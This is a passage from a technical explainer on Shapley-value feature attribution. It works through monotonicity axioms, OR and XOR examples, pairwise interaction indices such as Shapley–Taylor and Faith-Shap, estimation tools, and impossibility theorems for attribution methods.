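With more features, the same reasoning needs a chain of games. Pintér gives an example with three players who are worth nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 1, players 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. To find player 2's share, we first raise the worth of players 1 and 3 to 2 and the total to 4, which makes players 1 and 2 symmetric without changing player 2's contributions. We then lower the worth of players 1 and 2 to 2 and the total to 3, which makes all three players symmetric, so each gets 1. This second step doesn't change player 3's contributions, so player 3 also gets 1 in the middle game, leaving 1.5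 each for players 1 and 2. Player 2 also gets 1.5 in the original game, because its contributions are the same there.

Like the other axioms, strong monotonicity applies to v, and a feature with a stronger effect in the model does not always make larger contributions in v. Sundararajan and Najmi compare √x + y with x + y, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is independent of y. The second function rises faster with x throughout this range. But at x = 2, averaging over the data gives x a share of about 0.032 in the first function and 0 in the second, because √2 is slightly above the average of √x, while 2 is the average of x. With a fixed baseline of x = 1, the share would rise from about 0.41 in the first function to 1 in the second.

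### Sign preservation and its relatives

Sign preservation means that a feature that never lowers v can't get a negative share. We can prove this by comparing v with z, the value function that is zero for every coalition. If feature i never lowers v by joining a coalition, its contributions in v are at least as large as those in z, so strong monotonicity gives it at least as large a share in v as in z. In z, the shares add up to zero by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so i gets zero. Its share in v therefore can't be negative. Reversing the inequalities shows that a feature that never raises v can't get a positive share.

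Strong monotonicity alone does not guarantee that the share in z is zero. Suppose a rule computes the Shapley values and then always transfers 5 units from feature 1 to feature 2. The rule satisfies efficiency and strong monotonicity, but it gives feature 1 a share of −5 when that feature has no effect.

For additive rules, sign preservation also implies strong monotonicity, so the two are equivalent. If i contributes at least as much to every coalition in w as in v, then adding i never lowers a coalition's value in w − v. By sign preservation, i's share of w − v is non-negative. By additivity, that share equals i's share in w minus its share in v, so i receives at least as much in w as in v.

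Work on path methods, which extend Integrated Gradients to paths other than a straight line, uses similar conditions under other names. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) defines conditional nonnegativity: if the function never falls as one variable increases, and that variable does increase, its share must not be negative. Non-decreasing positivity, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025), applies to all features at once. If the function never falls as the features move towards their explained values, no feature may get a negative share.

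Both conditions cover the values between the baseline and the explained input, whereas sign preservation with a fixed baseline involves only the corners. For example, the function −6x₁x₂(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1), is zero at all four corners, so both Shapley values are zero. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a share of −1 and feature 2 a share of 1. The negative share doesn't violate conditional nonnegativity, because the function falls as x₁ increases whenever x₂ is strictly between 0 and 1.

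Neither condition determines a unique method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that, for sufficiently smooth functions, any average of path methods that never move a feature backwards satisfies non-decreasing positivity, efficiency, linearity and the null-feature condition. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both such averages.

### Why monotonicity does not replace symmetry

Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency makes symmetry redundant. Their theorem uses only efficiency, consistency and missingness, the rule that features absent from the explained input get zero credit. Lundberg and colleagues repeated the claim in the paper on fever and cough.

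Sundararajan and Najmi refute it with the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1). Their alternative rule always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and gives each one its marginal contribution. With a baseline of zeros, features 1 and 2 get 0 and feature 3 gets 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3. These contributions always add up to the total. Each share is the feature's contribution to one fixed coalition, so it can't fall when all of the feature's contributions rise.

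Sundararajan and Najmi use independent features that equal 1 with a small probability ε, and get nearly the same shares: ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01, feature 3 gets 0.99. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) also gives a counterexample and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry.

Under the path-based method, cough loses credit only because the order of the features changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues give the usual explanation, which attributes the method's inconsistency to its use of a single order. But a single order is consistent if it is the same for every model. With fever always first, cough would get 40 in model A and 45 in model B.

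### Dropping symmetry on purpose

Fixed orders are a special case of asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). The user chooses a probability for each joining order, and each feature gets its average contribution under those probabilities. Equal probabilities give the ordinary Shapley value.

All such rules satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-feature axiom. Frye and colleagues state that no other rules do, but that is true only if sign preservation is also required. For example, a rule for two features could give feature 1 its solo effect plus twice the interaction I, and feature 2 its solo effect minus I. This rule satisfies the three axioms, but it divides an AND into 2 and −1, which no set of probabilities can produce.

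Dropping symmetry mainly lets the attribution reflect knowledge about causes. If two features completely determine each other, they carry the same information, even when one causes the other. A value function that averages over matching data then makes them symmetric, so the Shapley value gives them equal credit. If the order of the two features is fixed instead, the first gets all the credit, whether it is the cause or the effect. The user doesn't need a complete causal graph, since all orders consistent with the known relationships can be weighted equally.

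Frye and colleagues tested the causes-first approach on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. They attributed about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy to sex.

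Features can be added in a different order to suit a different question. In a test for discrimination, variables that count as legitimate reasons for a decision can be added before a sensitive attribute such as gender, which then gets credit only for what those variables leave unexplained. In a time series, observations can be added in time order, so that each gets credit for what it adds to the earlier ones.

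The choice of order also determines how credit for a joint effect is assigned, which may not be what the user intended. With two features, the one that joins second gets the whole interaction. When a cause and its effect carry the same information, the interaction is usually negative, so the cause gets more credit by joining first. In an AND, the interaction is positive, so joining first reduces the cause's credit. If we treated fever as a cause of cough in model A, fever's share would fall from 30 to 20.

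This can happen even when the features are independent, as they are in the two trees. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that symmetric and asymmetric values are equal if the value function treats features as independent. This is true when the model adds up separate effects, but not when features interact.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that causal orders are harder to interpret when a model predicts a cause from its effects. Suppose an infection causes a fever and the fever causes sweating. If a model predicts infection from the two symptoms, the causal order puts fever first, and sweating gets no credit if it adds no information once fever is known. In a causal chain that leads to the predicted outcome, the feature furthest from the outcome comes first instead, and gets credit for all the information it provides on its own.

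## OR: two features that can replace each other

A fire alarm with two smoke detectors usually sounds when either one triggers. Its output is a logical OR, which equals 1 if at least one feature is 1. Suppose both detectors have triggered, so the explained input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The table compares the OR with an AND and with the plain average of the two features:

| Features present | OR | AND | Average, (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
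|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the OR, each solo effect is 1 and I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the feature that joins second adds nothing. Each share is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The average has solo effects of 1/2 and no interaction, so its shares are 1/2, like those of the OR and the AND.

Symmetry and efficiency are enough to produce this result. If v is 0 with no features, a with either one alone, and 1 with both, the features are symmetric and must split the total of 1 equally. This holds for any value of a, even 5 or −5.

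### What the equal shares leave out

When one feature returns to its baseline, the AND falls from 1 to 0, the average falls to 1/2, and the OR stays at 1. Each feature gets a share of 1/2 in all three cases, so the alarm's owner can't tell from the shares whether the alarm would still sound if one detector had not triggered.

With two features, removing feature 1 from the full set lowers the output by φ₁ + I/2, where φ₁ is the feature's share and I is the interaction. A reader who knows the share therefore needs only the interaction to work out the loss.

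Shapley values lose more information as the number of features grows. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, each with its own value, but a Shapley explanation contains only ten attributions and the value of the empty coalition. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) points out that Shapley values alone can't show whether a model adds up separate effects or relies on complex interactions.

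Averaging over data doesn't solve the problem. If the two features are independent and each equals 1 half the time, the OR has an average output of 3/4, and each feature gets a share of 1/8 at (1, 1). The additive function 1/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/4 has the same average output, and the same output and shares at (1, 1). But changing x₁ from 1 to 0 there lowers the additive function's output to 3/4, while the OR's output stays at 1.

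Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove that Shapley values are a reliable basis for testing hypotheses about a model only if the possible models contain no interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that data set.

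Checking whether an additive model can reproduce a classifier's predictions is a better test for interactions than checking whether it can match the classifier's accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking at similar training examples, had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than additive models. An additive model can therefore match a classifier's accuracy even when the classifier has interactions.

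### Reporting the interaction separately

The main reply to this problem is to keep the Shapley values and report the interaction beside them. (Other proposals change how the rule divides a negative interaction.) Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values, which form a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. For features i and j, the off-diagonal entry is

Φᵢⱼ = ½ Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

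where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither feature. The second bracket is the pairwise interaction when S is already present, and the weights average it over those coalitions. The factor ½ divides the result between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ.

The diagonal entry is the feature's main effect, which is its Shapley value minus the other entries in its row. Each row therefore adds up to a Shapley value. With two features, the only possible S is the empty coalition, so each off-diagonal entry is I/2:

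| Function | Each main effect | Each off-diagonal entry | Each Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The same calculation separates the two effects in the fever and cough models. In model A, the main effects are 20 and 20 and each off-diagonal entry is 10. In model B, which adds 10 points for a cough, the main effect of cough rises to 25 and the other entries stay the same.

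*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, part of the documentation for the software library shapiq, gives an example with California house prices. For a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. When the explanation includes pairs of features, longitude still has a large effect of its own, but all the credit for latitude moves to its interaction with longitude.

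The OR pattern also occurs in trained models. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) studied a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on Boston house prices. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning their interaction had the opposite sign to their main effects. They think this is because the features are correlated, so one repeats part of the information in another.

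A negative interaction can mean that two features are redundant or that one suppresses the other. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which measures interactions between inputs to models that turn images and instructions into actions, interprets negative values in both ways. Suppose feature 1 alone gives an output of 2, feature 2 alone gives 0, and both together give 1. The interaction is −1, as in the OR, but here feature 2 suppresses feature 1. The two cases differ in their main effects, which are 2 and 0 here but 1 and 1 in the OR.

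### Three features and three answers

With two features, the common interaction indices all give the same value I for the pair. They can differ when the model has a joint effect of more features than the explanation's order, which is the size of the largest feature set that gets its own number. An explanation of order two has numbers only for single features and pairs, so the indices can differ in how they account for the joint effect of three features in x₁·x₂·x₃.

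At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present, and the index weights these two cases equally. SHAP interaction values use the same weighted average but multiply it by 1/2.

The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. A single feature gets the effect it has alone, which is 0 here. For a pair, the index measures the interaction between the two features given those that joined before both of them, then averages it over all joining orders. In the product, this interaction is 1 if the pair joins last and 0 otherwise, and each of the three pairs joins last in a third of the orders.

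Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. These are the numbers whose sums come closest to v across all coalitions, measured by weighted squared error, subject to an exact match for the empty and full coalitions.

For the product, by symmetry, each feature gets the same number a and each pair the same number b. The fit must be exact for the full coalition, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = 1/3 − a. The fitted value is then a for a coalition of one feature and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for a coalition of two, while the true value is 0 for both. These coalitions all have equal weight when there are three features, so we minimise a² + (a + 1/3)². This gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

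All three indices satisfy versions of additivity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom for interactions. These are not enough to single out one index, even with efficiency added, so each index needs a further condition:

| Index | Each pair in x₁·x₂·x₃ | Each single feature | Efficiency across all reported numbers | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | no | recursion |
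| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | yes | interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | yes | best fit to v |

- Recursion defines a pair's interaction as the change in one member's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the product, feature 1 gets 0 if feature 2 is always absent and 1/2 if it is always present, so the interaction is 1/2.
- Interaction distribution requires that a pure joint effect give nothing to smaller sets below the explanation's order. An explanation of order two must therefore place the whole effect of x₁·x₂·x₃ on pairs.
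- Best fit requires that the reported numbers minimise a weighted squared error of the kind described above.

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency because its single-feature values are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output. For a product of n features, the pairs add another n/2, which is 3/2 for three features. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index inflates interactions.

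SHAP interaction values restore efficiency by subtracting each feature's share of its interactions from its Shapley value. For the three-feature product, each main effect is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, the same as in Faith-Shap. The results differ for the four-feature product x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄, where SHAP interaction values give each pair 1/3 in total and each feature a main effect of −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

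These negative numbers are awkward because no feature lowers the output of a product of zeros and ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where they expect each main effect to be 1. They print the main effect under the Shapley interaction index as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, so the main effect becomes negative when c is above 6, not 3. The objection still holds, and it applies equally to Faith-Shap. A feature that never lowers the output cannot have a negative Shapley value, but its main effect can be negative under either method.

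Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor bases the value of a single feature only on what that feature does alone. They describe a task for 11 people that produces nothing unless at least two take part. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can produce anything alone. It must then divide the total output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, which gives each pair +0.1, although the formula subtracts 0.1 for each pair.

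The choice between Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap depends on what the reader wants to know. Each of Shapley–Taylor's single-feature numbers is the observable effect of adding that feature to the baseline. Faith-Shap's individual numbers have no such simple meaning, but together they fit v more closely. In the three-feature product, Faith-Shap's total squared error over the six intermediate coalitions is 1/6, compared with 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor.

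### What a report on pairs still leaves out

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and their own extension of SHAP interaction values give the same explanation if its order is at least as high as that of the largest interaction in the model. The proof covers value functions that average over data and break the dependence between present and absent features. It also covers those that use matching data, provided all features are independent. Below that order, different functions can have the same explanation, just as AND, OR and the average have the same Shapley values.

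Four functions of three features show how this happens at order two. Besides AND, OR and the average, they include a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two features are 1. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, every feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 in all four:

| Function | Shapley–Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap: single, pair | Output after removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
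| AND | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0 |
| OR | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 | 1 |
| Majority | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 2/3 |

Shapley–Taylor can't distinguish the majority vote from the AND, and Faith-Shap can't distinguish it from the average. In both cases, removing one feature affects the two functions differently, which is the same information the Shapley values left out for two features. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving 0 to every pair in the majority vote, and that criticism also applies to Faith-Shap here.

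Enouen and Liu prove a general version for Faith-Shap. Order-k Faith-Shap is reliable for testing hypotheses only if the possible models contain no interactions of more than k features.

Raising the order to three would separate all four functions, because the trio would then have its own number. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the explanations range from the Shapley values at order one to the full list of dividends at order d. The full list loses no information, but with 20 features it has more than a million numbers.

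### Computing interactions for current models

For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues compute the whole SHAP interaction matrix by running their fast Shapley algorithm twice for each feature, once with the feature always present and once with it always absent. They report that computing the Shapley values takes 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. At that speed, the 200 runs needed for the matrix would take about 16 seconds.

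For other models, the open-source Python library shapiq is widely used. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe how to calculate 18 indices and related quantities exactly, or estimate them from a sample of coalitions. They recommend k-SII as the default, which at order two gives the same main effects and pair totals as SHAP interaction values. In their tests, explanations that included pairs matched v much more closely than Shapley values alone did.

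Muschalik and colleagues computed the value of every coalition for games with up to 16 players, which takes up to 65,536 evaluations per game. They published 2,042 such games so that others can test estimation methods without repeating the work.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, extend exact Faith-Shap to 20 features, or about a million coalitions, and calculate it in less than 10 seconds. They report that their method is up to 85 times as fast as shapiq's exact method, which builds a table with a row and a column for every coalition. At 20 features, that table would have about a trillion entries. Their method avoids the table but still needs v for every coalition. If each model call took a tenth of a second, collecting those values would take about 29 hours.

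Larger inputs require estimates. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains a set of decision trees to predict its outputs. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly. An optional step uses the trees' prediction errors to correct the estimates.

In tests on 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods, often by several orders of magnitude. One explanation of SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, used 2,048 model calls. Explanations of CLIP, an older model of the same kind, used between 1,000 and 100,000 calls for inputs with about 60 to 72 players. An exact calculation for 72 players would need more than 10²¹ calls. ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features.

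The evidence for accuracy is strongest for small inputs and tree models, where the true interactions are known. Thies and colleagues evaluated every coalition only for games with up to 25 players. They had no true values for CLIP, so they tested how well the estimated Banzhaf-type interactions predicted the effect of adding and removing parts of the input. The correction step helps most with fewer than 30 players. For larger inputs, it can make interaction estimates worse unless the number of model calls is very large, because sampling error grows with the number of players and the size of the interaction.

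Averaging over data adds another source of error. Bordt and von Luxburg used up to a million data samples to estimate v for a checkerboard pattern whose output depends on a joint effect of several features. They could measure a three-feature effect precisely, but they could only detect a seven-feature effect, not measure it well. With too few samples, the estimates also contained spurious effects of smaller feature sets.

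For language models, *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that scales to over 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. The method can fail if that assumption is wrong, and it may still need too many model calls when each call is slow or expensive. Its successor, ProxySPEX, achieves similar accuracy with a tenth of the calls, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026).

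The same review notes that people still find interactions between words hard to interpret. Researchers tested SPEX on questions that require facts from several documents, and compared its results with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant. A flat list of marked words can't show whether a model needs two words together or whether either one is enough.

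## XOR against a fixed baseline: features that matter and receive zero

Many staircases have one light and two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so flipping either switch always changes it. This is an XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. It differs from an OR only at (1, 1), where the OR outputs 1.

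With the baseline (0, 0), the four possible inputs give these shares:

| Explained input | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A switch gets all the credit when it is the only one up. When both are up, the light is off and neither switch gets any credit, although flipping either one would turn the light on.

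For binary inputs, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At (1, 1), each feature has a solo effect of 1 and the interaction is −2. Shapley values split the interaction equally, so each feature receives 1 − 2/2 = 0. OR equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so its interaction is −1 and each feature receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. An explanation that lists the interaction separately would show 1, 1 and −2 for XOR at (1, 1), but three zeros for a model that always outputs 0.

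### What the axioms settle at (1, 1)

Each feature adds 1 when it joins the empty coalition, so the two are symmetric and must get equal shares. The output at (1, 1) is the same as at the baseline, so by efficiency the shares add up to zero, which means both are zero. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency gives this answer, however it treats interactions in other cases. A rule that always adds feature 1 first violates symmetry and gives shares of 1 and −1.

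Integrated Gradients also assigns zero to both features for x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. But it assigns 1/3 to x₁ and −1/3 to x₂ for x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂², which has the same outputs on the four binary inputs.

Sign preservation doesn't apply here, because each feature contributes +1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second.

The zeros correctly account for the difference between the output and the baseline output, because there is no difference. They are misleading only if someone takes them to mean that the switches have no effect.

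### Zero without being a null feature

A null feature also gets zero. With the baseline (0, 0), feature 2 has a share of zero in each of these cases:

| Model and explained input | Contribution if feature 2 joins first | Contribution if it joins second | Output if only feature 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | stays at 1 |
| XOR at (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

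The model x₁ does not depend on feature 2. XOR does, but at (1, 0) feature 2 already has its baseline value, so it is null in v. The zero results from cancellation only at (1, 1).

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that although the null-feature axiom gives every null feature a share of zero, a feature with a share of zero need not be null. They show that contributions of opposite sign can cancel when v is an average output under interventions on the features, but they don't claim that this is common in practice.

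A feature's contributions can't cancel out if adding it never lowers v. This holds when v measures how well the best possible predictor performs with the features in S, since extra information can't make the best predictor worse. A feature with a share of zero is then null, but one with a positive share may still be unnecessary in the full model. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. X₁ adds nothing once X₃ is known, but it still gets credit for what it adds to coalitions without X₃.

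The individual contributions show whether a zero average comes from cancellation or from a null feature. For a null feature they are all zero, while for XOR at (1, 1) about half are +1 and half are −1. Software that samples joining orders already computes these contributions, so reporting their spread beside the average would reveal the cancellation with almost no extra computation.

### Changing the baseline to (0, 1)

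Suppose the baseline is now (0, 1), with only the second switch up and the light on. For the explained input (1, 1), the coalition values are v(none) = 1, v(1) = 0, v(2) = 1 and v(both) = 0. Feature 1 lowers the output by 1 in either order, and feature 2 already has its baseline value, so the shares are −1 and 0. The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

| Explained input | Output | Shares with baseline (0, 0) | Shares with baseline (0, 1) |
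|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

The cancellation now occurs at (1, 0), where both features differ from the baseline. Each has a solo effect of −1, and the interaction is +2. With the old baseline, feature 1 got full credit for the light being on at this input. It now gets none, because the light is also on at the new baseline.

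The shares at (1, 1) are unequal under the new baseline, although XOR treats its two features alike. This doesn't violate symmetry, because the features make different contributions in v. Sundararajan and Najmi's symmetry axiom for models, rather than value functions, applies only when the two features have the same explained value and the same baseline value. The switches meet the second condition with baseline (0, 0) but not with (0, 1).

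Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, including the baseline. For XOR, readers can't interpret the shares without knowing the baseline. Averaging over data mixes several baselines, so the shares depend on how common each one is.

### Parity: the answer depends on whether n is odd

XOR extends to n features as parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of features are 1. Suppose all n features are 1 and the baseline is all zeros. The output switches between 0 and 1 each time a feature joins. A feature contributes +1 if it joins in an odd-numbered position and −1 if it joins in an even-numbered one, and all positions are equally likely.

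If n is even, there are as many odd positions as even ones, and each feature gets 0. If n is odd, there is one extra odd position, and each feature gets 1/n. Symmetry and efficiency give the same result, because the features must share an output of 0 or 1 equally. If only k of the features are 1, the others are null and get 0, and each of the k gets 1/k if k is odd and 0 if k is even.

Going from nine features to ten therefore changes every share from 1/9 to 0, even though flipping any one feature always flips the output in both models.

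A set of k features has a dividend of (−2)ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 for a single feature, −2 for a pair and 4 for a trio. With three features, each one belongs to two pairs and one trio, so its share is 1 − 2 + 4/3 = 1/3. With ten features, the dividend of the full set is −512. The absolute values of all the dividends add up to 29,524, but the positive and negative dividends cancel to give an output of 0.

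Shapley values for parity are also hard to estimate from samples. With nine features, each feature's correct share is about 0.11, but each sampled order contributes either +1 or −1. An average over 100 orders has a standard error of about 0.1 and has the wrong sign about 11% of the time.

### The impossibility theorems

People often use attributions to judge what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that these judgments can be no better than guessing. The result covers every complete and linear attribution method, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency. The proof uses linearity for models that add up a separate function of each feature. In these models, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

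The theorems concern a user who applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the explained input. For example, a rejected loan applicant looking for something to change may want to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Another user may want to know whether the model relies on a feature that should be irrelevant.

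Two rates measure how good the rule is: how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and how often it correctly reports that it is absent. Guessing without the attribution can always make these rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

A model that adds up separate functions shows why. Suppose a feature enters the model through a function g and has the value 1 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline. Its share is g(1) − g(0). Whether g is flat or rises steeply near 1, it can take any value at 0, because it can change freely in between. A flat g and a steep g can therefore both produce a share of 5, 0 or −5, so the user can't tell from the share which one the model contains.

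The argument needs two assumptions. First, at least one reference value must lie outside the small region the user is asking about; otherwise, the model's behaviour in that region would limit the possible shares. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with different values elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet this second requirement.

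This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about trained models. In the experiments on trained neural networks, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly at relevant inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

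XOR is only an analogy to these theorems, because their proof uses continuous features and models without interactions, where nothing cancels between features. In both cases, the attribution compares the input with a reference, while the user is asking about a change from the input. For the staircase at (1, 1), the user can test this directly with two evaluations. The light is on at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), so each switch matters.

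### Later answers

One response is to ask which models are simple enough for attributions to be useful. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of models a user considers possible. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one than the prediction alone does, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random labels.

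A crude version of this test is to count the possible models. There are 16 functions that turn two binary features into a binary output, and 8 of them output 0 at (1, 1). Learning that both shares are zero, with baseline (0, 0), reduces the 8 to 2. The remaining functions are XOR, where both features always matter, and the function that always outputs 0, where neither ever does.

Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values that average over data are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the average output, the shares depend only on the model's outputs at points that match the explained input in at least one feature. A deep tree can fit any sample of other points using tiny regions that contain no matching points, so the shares don't restrict its outputs at the sampled points. The shares are also uninformative for additive models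 built from deep trees, even though these models have no interactions.

Shapley values can still help show whether a model uses a feature at all. Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether the feature's share varies across inputs, and warn against judging from one input. For example, in the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), feature 1's share is cos(2πx₁), which is zero at x₁ = 1/4 even though the function depends on x₁.

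A feature can get zero at every input in the data and still affect the output. Suppose the staircase records contain only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), feature 1 gets zero at all three, but changing it from 0 to 1 takes the output from 1 at (0, 1) to 0 at (1, 1). *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a similar example for Shapley values that average over data. The data points lie on a ring, and a feature that affects the output gets zero at every point on it.

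Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a model can do without a feature if and only if the feature's share is zero for every combination of the values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur in the data. In practice, they recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before averaging the absolute shares. If the three staircase inputs are equally common, shuffling produces (1, 0) about one time in nine. Feature 1 has a share of 1 at that input, so its average rises from 0 to about 1/9.

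Other proposals change the attribution itself. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. Grouping the two features would not help with XOR at (1, 1), because the group would receive the total, which is zero.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive and keep only linearity. In one version of their method, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the other varies uniformly between 0 and 1. For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, each feature scores 1/2 at every input, including (1, 1), so dropping completeness removes the zeros, but the scores don't show what the switches do.

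*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof, which has been checked in the proof system Lean, relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently. The zeros in XOR arise within a single model, so choosing among models would not remove them.

Recent evidence supports testing effects directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions with the effects of interventions on features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a neural network's internal activity. Most associations between the two disappeared after statistical correction. Attributions contained some information about the direction of individual effects. They could also be used to identify sentiment the researchers had inserted,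 with accuracy well above chance, but not to locate deletions. Agreement between attribution methods did not track agreement with the measured effects.

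## XOR averaged over data: equal shares that depend on the distribution

With the baseline (0, 0), the two staircase switches get no credit when both are up, because each one's contributions cancel. The result changes if absent features take average values instead. Suppose the switches are independent and each is up half the time. Knowing the position of one switch then doesn't help to predict whether the light is on:

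| Features present | v at (1, 1) | v at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| feature 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

Only the feature that joins second changes v, so XOR is now a pure joint effect that the features share equally. Each gets +1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. SHAP's documentation reports the same −0.25 at (1, 1) and (0, 0) for a decision tree trained on 100 balanced examples.

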